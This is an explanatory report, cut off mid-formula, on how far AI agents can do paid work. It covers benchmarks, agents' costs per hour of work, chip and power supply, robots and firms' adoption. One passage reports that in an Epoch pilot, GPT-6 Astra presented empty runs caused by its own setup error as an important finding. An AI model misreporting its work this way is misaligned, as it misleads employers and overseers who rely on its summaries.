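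AI graders would be cheaper than people, but the one the Center for AI Safety built was far too lenient on newer models. The Center had calibrated it to match human evaluators' pass rate on older models, yet it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, when people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, when people had passed 8.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the 3D model the picture supposedly showed was malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, which takes the same computer skills that the agents lack. The AI judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so it can help track progress, but it can't establish how much work a client would accept.

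### The jump in mid-2026

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. In June 2026, the figure was still only 4.2%. That month, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026) that Udari Madhushani Sehwag, head of security and policy research at Scale AI, didn't expect agents' abilities to improve quickly. Less than three weeks later, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a top score of 16.1%.

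Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got that score, which The Decoder says covered the 218 projects evaluated so far. Its score on the full set is 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error would put the pass rate between about 12% and 21%, so luck can't explain the rise from 2.5%. Luck could explain why Opus 4.8 passed 20 projects and GPT-5.5 passed 15.

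The setup improved along with the models. The first agents had a budget of $30 a project and, according to Brand and Burnham, a one-hour time limit. The new ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety hasn't published results for the old models in the new setup, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the setup. But the models probably account for a good part of it. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same tools, although it also had a larger budget, $150 a project compared with $50.

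If every attempt used its full $150 budget, Fable 5 would cost about $950 per acceptable project, compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. Most attempts cost less than the cap, so the true figure is lower, but it excludes the cost of checking which sixth of the projects is usable. An agent with this success rate is worth using when checking is quick or when a failed attempt gives a person a useful start. It would be a poor replacement for the freelancer on the average project.

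Scale Labs' leaderboard stops at Fable 5. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI has released its GPT-6 models, so 15.8% probably understates what the best agents could do by December 2026.

### What a high score would show

Brand and Burnham argue that even a score of 95% on all three tests wouldn't amount to automating the professions involved. Each task has one set of instructions and one delivery, whereas real clients change their minds, answer questions and comment on drafts. The tasks also come without a company's policies, strategy and history, and their creators have removed confidential information, which may make the tasks simpler. The Remote Labor Index leaves out any project that requires talking to the client, which is a large part of the job for many freelancers.

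Brand and Burnham expect high scores to change work the way coding agents have changed programming, with people doing less by hand and spending more time planning, delegating and checking. That could still be a very large change. A designer who checks ten drafts a day instead of making one has a different job, and a firm might need fewer designers.

Existing tests also miss most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 tests that AI hasn't yet mastered to the US government's list of 923 occupations. Only 208 of them have even one task covered by at least five test questions. Among the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations, only 12 do. Mercor sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the figures are still a good reason not to extrapolate results for bankers and video editors to the whole economy.

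Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's work, judging the results by the standards it sets for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

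A capable employee would be unlikely to make some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about the models' abilities. An employer who read only the summary could easily have believed it.

Epoch had also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once a model can do them makes the remaining test harder, so the average score will understate progress. Even so, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newest, on the remaining tasks, and none met the standard.

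### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software offers a cleaner comparison, because automatic tests and human reviewers can judge the same work. In August 2025 METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but reviewers found none of that code ready to add to the project as it stood. Common problems included missing documentation, too few tests and poor code quality. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix code that had passed, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task. The agent had therefore done useful work, but less of it was finished than the test results suggested.

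For its follow-up in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Because maintainers are evidently strict or inconsistent, METR adjusted the AI results. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests.

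The models tested in that study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tested models also could not respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor would. The result therefore shows that automatic scores overstate how much code is ready to use, but not that agents cannot write acceptable code.

### Research without a score to aim at

Part of a researcher's job is to decide what would count as an answer, whereas a software maintainer already knows what the code is supposed to do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on this kind of work for a project called CRUX. They found two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave the agent each paper's main question and asked the original researchers to grade the result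 as conference reviewers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is receiving a different kind of data from what it expects.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and access to the web and rented GPUs. The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

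The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and completed large literature reviews without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to make their papers more appealing.

The agents failed mainly at deciding what to do next. Their first ideas resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it was looking for would work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded mostly by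 adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The trial was small, with five runs on two questions. These included two pilots that the researchers thought too poor to send for review and a later run with GPT-5.6 Sol that had many of the same problems. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the team are well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They disclose this, and in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team for future trials.

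The trial also didn't compare the agents with a good researcher given the same question and six days. The original researchers spent months on their papers. A good researcher might also have failed to write a paper worthy of NeurIPS in six days, but would probably have used the remaining time and money to try something else. The way the agents failed is therefore more informative than their grades.

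*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study, gave agents a numerical target, so the results didn't depend on reviewers' taste. The agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Work that is easy to score can therefore still be hard to automate if raising the score takes a new idea.

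### Is the gap getting wider?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. There is strong evidence that a gap exists. Agents can finish week-long technical tasks with clear goals, but they fail at research projects of about the same length and fall short of Epoch's standards when doing its everyday work.

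The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. To show growth, researchers need to measure both kinds of work repeatedly, and the CRUX trial has reported only one round. METR's study of maintainers covers models released over more than a year, and it found that the share of solutions maintainers would accept rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed automatic tests. METR is less certain of that trend than of the gap itself.

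The Remote Labor Index is evidence against the view that agents improve only where software can check their work. No program can reliably score its projects, yet the best result rose about sixfold in eight months. But the client has already decided what to make, so these projects are less open-ended than research. Agents could improve quickly at them while improving slowly at choosing a research question or recognising a dead end.

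So if work comes with a clear brief, needing a person to judge it probably won't by itself protect it from automation. There is too little evidence to estimate how fast agents are improving at work where they must also decide what is worth doing. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run their trial on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those agents still abandon good ideas after a few hours, the case for a growing gap will be much stronger.

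## Running AI labour at scale: computing, power and robots

If an agent does a job well enough that clients accept the result, its effect on the economy depends on the cost of a human-equivalent hour and the number of copies that can run at once. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work a skilled person would do in an hour, however long the agent takes.

Both depend on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, which average about three-quarters of an English word. The formulas are

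cost per human-equivalent hour = tokens per hour of work × price per token

number of copies = tokens per second that the chips can produce ÷ tokens per second that one worker needs

An AI agent could be cheap to run but available only in small numbers. If it cost $5 an hour but the world's chips could run only 10,000 copies, a few firms would profit from it and most workers would not notice.

### What an hour of work costs

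In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated from METR's software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour's work.

Prices have changed since then, and this calculation leaves out the text that an agent reads. At every step, an agent resends the history of the job to the model, including its instructions, files and earlier results. Providers keep recently processed text in a cache and charge much less for it. Willison (2026), a programmer whose blog tracks model prices, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens of new input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output.

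We can calculate a more current figure by taking Epoch AI's range as the agent's output and assuming that the agent reads 25 tokens for every one it writes, with four-fifths of its input cached. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses those proportions for coding agents. At the low end of the range, an hour of work takes 100,000 output tokens ($4), 500,000 new input tokens ($4) and 2 million cached input tokens ($0.80), for a total of $8.80.

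| Model | Price per million tokens (new input / cached input / output) | Cost per hour of work, low | Cost per hour of work, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $1 / $50 | $12 | $120 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $0.40 / $40 | $8.80 | $88 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.01 / $0.50 | $0.12 | $1.20 |

These rough figures assume that newer models need as many tokens as GPT-5 did, and they will be too high if Epoch AI's token counts already include some input. The hour refers to software work by someone new to the project, which is how METR times its tasks. Luna is a small model that would fail many of the tasks Astra can do, so its low price matters only for easier work.

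Employers also pay for failures and for checking. If a run costs *c*, checking it costs *v*, and a share *p* of runs pass, each accepted result costs (*c* + *v*) ÷ *p*. If a run costs $8.80, checking it takes $20 of someone's time, and 80% of runs pass, an accepted hour of work costs $36. Even if the model were free, that hour would cost $25. For work like this, a cheaper model would help much less than one whose output needed less checking.

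### The $25 threshold

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected computing to be the problem. Their budget of $25 an hour left perhaps $8 for inference, with similar amounts for training and a robot body. They based their estimate of the computing needed for inference on the human brain. Earlier estimates had put the brain at around 10^15 operations per second, which they thought was far too low because a real neuron is much more complicated than an artificial one and computes even when it isn't firing. Their own estimate was 10^20 to 10^21, which would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour at 2023 prices.

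Getting from there to $25 would take a roughly 100,000-fold improvement. They expected better chips to provide a factor of 10 to 100, so the rest would have to come from AI that needs less computing than a brain. They put the chance of reaching $25 by 2043 at 16%, assuming researchers had already invented the necessary algorithms.

GPT-5 needed far less. Epoch AI estimates that it performs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. At 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work, that averages between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 operations for each second of work. Even if GPT-5 also had to process 25 input tokens from scratch for every output token, the total would be less than 1/20,000 of the lower of the two brain estimates. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had enough computing in 2025 to perform about 10^25 operations a day for its users, which would be enough for only about one worker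 if a worker needed 10^20 operations per second.

But GPT-5 can't do most of what a brain does, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were estimating the cost of AI that can handle nearly all valuable work. They gave an 80% chance that such AI would need between one ten-thousandth and 10,000 times as much computing as a brain. The abilities GPT-5 lacks could require much more computing. If learning on the job multiplied the computing per hour by 1,000, for example, the cheapest Astra hour would cost $8,800.

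But the brain figure was meant to estimate roughly what human-level work would cost, and it has been wrong by a huge factor for every kind of desk work that AI has learned so far. The computing step should therefore get much better odds than 16% today, at least for desk work.

### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

AI is getting cheaper when the task stays the same. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. At the slower rate, a task that costs $10 today would cost 40 cents in two years. The researchers attribute about a threefold annual gain to better algorithms and most of the rest to better chips and competition.

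Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, higher spending accompanied about half of the measured progress. A firm's costs therefore fall sharply if its task is fixed, but may rise if it always uses the best model.

List prices can also be a poor guide to what a model costs to run. Willison reports scores and costs from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 all scored 53 on its index. Running the index cost $2,407 with Argon, $5,324 with Astra and $13,129 with Fable. Astra and Fable had the same price per token, so Fable cost more because of how it used tokens. Argon's price was introductory, and Google planned to double it in December.

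Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems. The agents used roughly 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical conversation about code, mostly because they kept rereading their own history. The most expensive of the four runs on a problem usually cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. Spending more didn't reliably improve accuracy, which levelled off at moderate cost. In the most expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. Models were also poor at predicting their own token use and consistently guessed too low, which makes it hard for a business to quote a fixed price for an agent's work.

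The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), asked whether costs were growing even faster than the length of tasks that agents can do. If so, METR's time horizons would increasingly describe work that nobody would pay agents to do. Using a METR chart, he estimated that agents at their most economical cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work. They cost much more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 reached $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as the human engineers, and OpenAI's older o3 reached $350 an hour.

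Ord's high figures are probably overestimates. He acknowledges that METR estimated the OpenAI models' costs from the prices of an older, more expensive model. His method also divides the budget at which a model's horizon stops growing by that horizon. This exaggerates the hourly cost, because some of the budget pays for successes on much longer tasks. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 was $1 to $10.

His case is stronger when agents are pushed to their limits. METR (2026) measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1% improvement took very roughly $2,500 of human labour. METR gave six agents large budgets. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found nothing that held up on retesting. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements and were better value than people at first, but people became better value somewhere below $3,000.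 Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens would have changed little.

METR explains this by saying that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found them, running it again mostly turns up the same ones. The same could be true of a thousand copies of an agent, so counting each copy as a worker could overstate what they can do on problems like this. Copies working on separate jobs, such as different customers' tax returns, don't duplicate each other's work.

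Total spending is growing quickly from a low base. *ACEM* (2026), a paper on estimating the costs of AI software development, cites a survey by the consultancy Gartner in which nearly a quarter of technology leaders spent $200 to $500 a month on coding tokens per developer, and about 6% spent more than $2,000. Gartner projects that this spending will overtake the average developer's salary by 2028. For a developer on $120,000 a year, that would require the typical figure to rise about thirtyfold. Firms would presumably spend that much only if each developer's agents did more than one developer's work, so it wouldn't mean that AI had become more expensive than people.

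### How many copies could run

Epoch AI has estimated the output of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. It assumed that all 3.4 million of them ran Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. The estimate depends heavily on how much text the model processes for each request.

An agent that writes 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work must write 28 to 278 tokens a second to keep pace with one person. Dividing Epoch AI's totals by those rates gives the number of copies.

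| Text read per request | Total output, tokens per second | Copies, if each needs 278 per second | Copies, if each needs 28 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 72 million | 720 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 22 million | 216 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 1.8 million | 18 million |

Each copy could work around the clock, about four times the hours of someone with a 40-hour week. For comparison, the world has about 3.5 billion workers.

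Several assumptions make these numbers too high. Companies use much of their computing to train models and run experiments. Demand also varies during the day, and the best models of late 2026 are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so each chip would support fewer copies. But the table also understates the total by leaving out 60% of the world's AI computing and a year of growth. Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 3.4 times a year, which would take the middle row to between 70 million and 700 million copies by the end of 2026.

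Estimates of how many workers AI could replace depend at least as much on how many tokens count as a day's human work as on the number of chips. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's potential workforce in two ways. It first assumed that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so OpenAI's roughly 19 trillion tokens a day would equal 80 million workers. The second estimate, based on the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's tasks, was 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

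The world already has enough chips to run tens of millions of AI agents on short, self-contained work. It has far fewer to spare for agents that carry long histories, which are the ones that would replace an employee for a week. Either kind of agent can do a whole job only if the underlying model is capable of it.

### Where the supply runs short

Long histories are expensive largely because of memory. To write a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6. One such read can serve hundreds of users at once. But the chip also has to read each user's stored request data separately, and that data grows with the length of the request. The arithmetic units then sit idle waiting for data.

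The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Jason Li's study for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026). Forecasts based only on raw computing power would have missed more than half of the growth in capacity.

Chip production is growing quickly too. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the chip designer Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's AI chips, measured by computing power, in a single quarter of 2026. But chips must be installed before they can be used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold computing power equal to about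 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, but only 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

Access to computing power is uneven. Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. A firm in a country with little computing power can rent it from abroad, but only while both governments allow this.

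Electricity adds little to the cost of each AI worker, but the total supply is scarce. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power needed by the world's AI chips in January at more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. If the Blackwell chips drew 40% of 10 gigawatts, each copy in the middle row of the table would use between 19 and 185 watts. Even at 185 watts, the electricity for an hour of work would cost about two cents. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered energy an even greater challenge than the cost of chips, but it barely affects the price of an AI worker of this kind.

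The difficulty is getting gigawatts of power to one site on time. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that they will use 6.7% to 12% in 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). New power stations and transmission lines often take longer to build than the data centres they supply.

Neighbours may also object. AIAIAI.FYI cites a Gallup poll from March 2026 in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. In a Pew survey that summer, 54% said data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. The site's map shows 96 large AI data centres that are running or under construction and eight projects that met resistance, some of which residents or courts blocked. The two lists come from different sources, so their ratio isn't a failure rate. So far, opposition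 seems to have moved and delayed projects more than it has reduced the total.

Financing may become the tightest limit. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) calculates that the four largest cloud companies invested almost $172 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 77% from a year earlier and more than they spent in all of 2023. Epoch AI expected total AI investment worldwide to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. Investment on this scale already takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. Doubling it again would require heavy borrowing or a large rise in revenue from AI.

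OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry because they started with a small share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that the two had 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. If they began with 20%, and their computing quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. From then on they could grow only as fast as the industry. For their computing to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI has dramatically sped up economic growth by then.

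Demand has been growing faster than supply. The number of tokens companies process has risen about tenfold a year, although many of those tokens come from small models. In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably close and would push up the price of large models. The price of renting an AI chip had already risen about 30% that year. But by November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each cut the token prices of their top models by 20%. Efficiency gains and competition seem to have outweighed the shortage's effect on published prices. A shortage can also lead to tighter usage limits, such as those Anthropic set for busy hours.

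### Buying too early

Companies could relieve a shortage by ordering more computing, but they have to order it a year or two before they use it. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why the company didn't buy as much computing as his forecasts seemed to justify. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.

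In his example, Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and began 2026 at an annual rate of about $10 billion. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could prepare by committing to spend $1 trillion a year on computing. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion, which is $750 billion a year less than the computing commitment.

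A company can be right about the technology and still ruin itself by buying far too much computing a year before the demand arrives. Buying too little is less risky. The company loses some sales and has less computing for research, but it still makes a profit and can buy more later.

Patel objected that someone who really expected a country of geniuses would buy $5 trillion of computing, because the geniuses could start their own companies or improve AI. Amodei replied that new drugs would still need trials and customers would take time to adopt the technology, so revenue would lag behind ability by an uncertain amount. He also said that there wasn't that much computing to buy. He thought the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly triple that each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029.

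Anthropic turned out to have bought too little computing for the months that followed, an expensive mistake but one it survived easily. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, much faster than tenfold a year. The company had to scramble for chips and agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI, along with part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that by the third quarter the company was spending nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure.

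Amodei has an interest in making his company's caution look wise, but any firm that borrows to build before it knows demand faces the same problem. If most of these firms respond as Anthropic did, computing will be scarce just when AI becomes much more useful, which will delay its wider use even if every forecast about the technology was correct.

### Why robots are harder

An AI agent that can write software still needs a robot to do physical work such as unloading a van. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave cheap, capable robots a 60% chance of arriving by 2043, assuming the AI software was developed and its cost fell far enough. They noted that robots still struggled with basic tasks after decades of effort.

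Language models learned from trillions of words that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable record of how hard to grip a wet glass or what a cable feels like as it slides into place. Language models help robots understand instructions, recognise objects and plan a sequence of steps, but carrying out each step is a separate skill.

Physical practice is also slow. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of an AI chef that improves its soufflé after each attempt. A faster computer doesn't make the soufflé bake faster. A hundred robots could bake at once and pool what they learned, but they would all start from the same bad recipe, so they would learn less than one robot making a hundred attempts in sequence. Developers can also train robots on recordings of people at work or in simulation, which can run faster than real time. Simulators model walking better than they model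 cloth, food or anything else that bends or spills.

A robot also has to react faster than an office agent, which can think for a minute before it answers. If a robot feels a glass slipping, it has a fraction of a second to respond. Many developers therefore use a large model for planning and a smaller, faster one for movement. Robots also can't undo some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, the way a coding agent can undo a faulty edit.

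Robots already do a lot of commercial work, mostly in places designed for them. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in operation. Nearly all of them repeat programmed movements, such as welding the same joint on every car.

General-purpose robots have done much less. The American company Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, in about 1,250 hours of work over 11 months. That is real factory work, at about 72 parts an hour, but it involves one movement with a few kinds of part, and the account comes from the company that sells the robots. Warehouse and hospital operators would want the same machine to do dozens of jobs, including ones nobody had set up for it.

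The purchase price may not be the main obstacle. A robot's hourly cost is roughly

(price + lifetime maintenance) ÷ hours worked + electricity + computing + supervision

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow $8 an hour for a robot body. At that rate, a robot that lasts 10,000 working hours could cost $80,000 including maintenance. The Chinese company Unitree has advertised a small humanoid, the G1, from $16,000, though the basic version lacks the hands needed for most jobs. Speed and supervision can easily matter more than the purchase price. If a robot costs $8 an hour but works at half a person's pace, it costs $16 per human-equivalent hour. If one $40-an-hour technician looks after five such robots, supervision adds another $16 per human-equivalent hour.

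### How fast robots could multiply

The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. From that base, annual production would take 13 years to reach 100 million if it doubled every year, about eight if it tripled, and four if it grew tenfold. The car industry shows that making 100 million a year is physically possible. It makes around 90 million vehicles a year, and a car weighs over 20 times as much as a humanoid, so a tenth of its output weighs about as much as 200 million robots. Weight is a crude guide, though, because robots need precise motors, gears and sensors that car factories don't make in those numbers.

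Growth could be much faster if robots built robots. Today a company that doubles its machines also has to find people to run them, and the supply of people grows slowly. If robots could do all the physical work and AI all the planning, the workforce would grow with the factories. A simple formula shows what follows:

yearly growth = share of output reinvested × equipment that each dollar of equipment can make in a year − wear

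Suppose a dollar's worth of factories and robots can make another dollar's worth in a year, and a tenth of the stock wears out each year. If the owners reinvest half of the output, the stock grows 40% a year and doubles about every two years. If they reinvest everything, it grows 90% a year. If a dollar's worth can make only 30 cents' worth in a year, the stock grows just 20% a year even when they reinvest everything, and takes nearly four years to double.

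Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, argued in 2025 that such an industrial explosion could start before robots were ready. In their first stage, AI directs human workers. They thought this might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the workers. They estimated that the whole system could then copy itself about once a year with existing physical technology.

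The main objection is that a doubling time calculated from the assembly line alone will be much too short. A factory that assembles robots in a month still needs chips, copper, electricity and buildings. If a new chip plant takes three years to build and a new mine takes ten, the robot factory will soon run short of chips and copper. Robots would also have to do nearly every job in the supply chain, because if they did only 95% of the work, the remaining 5% would need twice as many people each time output doubled.

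Supporters can answer that AI would design around scarce materials, and that construction is slow partly because labour is expensive and investors are cautious. That may be true, but investors would face Amodei's problem. They would have to pay for the factories before it was clear that the robots could do the work, and a firm that builds two years too early could fail even if robots later transform the economy.

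AI computing is probably the best current example of rapid industrial growth. It shows that the output of a complicated physical product can grow 2.5 times a year when buyers will pay almost any price. But AI chips began as a small part of the semiconductor industry and could take factory space, engineers and electricity from other uses. Industry as a whole couldn't draw on other sectors in the same way. Amodei, who expects AI to advance extremely fast, thinks economic growth might reach 10% to 20% a year, but not 300%.

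A steep fall in the human hours that go into each humanoid robot, including hours at the mines, power stations and chip plants that supply its maker, would be a better sign that a rapid expansion had begun than the number of robots shipped. Shipments alone would be a poor sign because people could be building every robot by hand.

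## Fitting AI into an organisation

Integration is the work a firm does to make a new technology part of its regular operations. For an AI agent, that includes buying it, connecting it to the firm's data, deciding what it may do, checking its output and reorganising other work around it. Even a cheap, capable agent can be of little use to a firm if one of these steps goes badly.

Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about using AI to develop software (*Agentic AI in Industry*, 2026). They graded each company by the most advanced use that had become part of its regular work. Seven companies used AI assistants. Four had agents that handled narrow tasks, such as reviewing code. One had several agents that passed work to each other under human direction. None let agents build complete software from a general description.

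Four of the 12 had experimented with more advanced agents than they used in regular work. The typical firm is probably further behind, because the interviewers recruited through professional networks and mostly reached people who already knew about AI.

### From purchase to regular use

A company that makes infusion pumps for hospitals might want an agent to fix bugs in the pumps' software. It would first have to decide whether the agent is worth buying, and sellers' figures are a poor guide. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) gives the example of DAX Copilot, which drafts doctors' notes. Microsoft advertised an average saving of five minutes per patient visit, but one study of 99 doctors and other providers found a saving of about 46 seconds, and a randomised trial found no statistically significant saving. The pump company could run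 its own trial, but someone would have to design it and measure the results. Many firms evidently skip this step. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes an executive who inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had gained.

The company's lawyers and security staff will then want to know where its code is going. In the interviews, confidentiality rules often required information to stay on company premises, so firms had to use smaller local models that were less capable than large cloud models. The lawyers may therefore not allow the model that impressed the manager. A regulated company may also have to reproduce old results, so it needs the supplier to keep old versions of the model available. It also needs to document how its tools can fail, which is difficult when the same request can produce different answers. The lawyers will also ask who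 pays if the agent causes harm, and that question alone can stop a project.

To fix a bug, the agent needs the bug report, the code, the pump's technical requirements and the relevant regulations. Different departments probably keep these in different systems. At one safety-regulated company, an AI search tool could answer direct questions from well-organised documents, but not questions that involved requirements, regulations and code together. A better tool that linked the sources still needed staff to define in advance what it should cover, and its cloud version couldn't access files stored elsewhere. Another company built its agents a database of internal documentation, then found that keeping it up to date with the code took a lot of work. One participant called it unfair to compare agents with developers, "since the agents do not have all the information."

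Next, the company has to decide what the agent may change. Letting it read code is fairly safe, but letting it alter the software in a working pump could injure someone. The companies that regularly used agents gave them tasks whose results people or automated tests could check before anything else depended on those results. No participant described an agent completing a whole stage of development alone. These limits make sense, but they reduce the savings, because a person still has to start each task, collect the result and pass it on.

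The agent also needs instructions that a new employee would pick up from colleagues. Models did worse with companies' own programming languages, internal definitions and hardware, which rarely appear in training data. Staff who used assistants often had to re-explain the background and the goal each time. Two participants said that for complex or unusual tasks, they could write the code themselves faster than they could check and debug the AI's version line by line.

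Even a good fix needs checking, because automated tests catch some faults but can't show that the code does what the company intended. One safety-regulated company required two people to review each change. As agents produce more code, reviewers fall behind, and some participants feared losing track of what was in their own software.

Finally, the company has to change the work around the agent. If the agent fixes ten bugs a day but a safety committee approves new software once a quarter, hospitals will still wait months for the fixes. The company with the most advanced use of AI had an advantage because it ran on a single cloud platform and had little old software. But one firm with its own programming languages and hardware also did well. Its code-review agents reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours, although people still ran the overall process.

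### What checking costs

Suppose an agent's attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *c*, and a person would charge *H* to do the job. If the agent fails, the person does the job from scratch. With a success rate of *p*, the average cost of using the agent is

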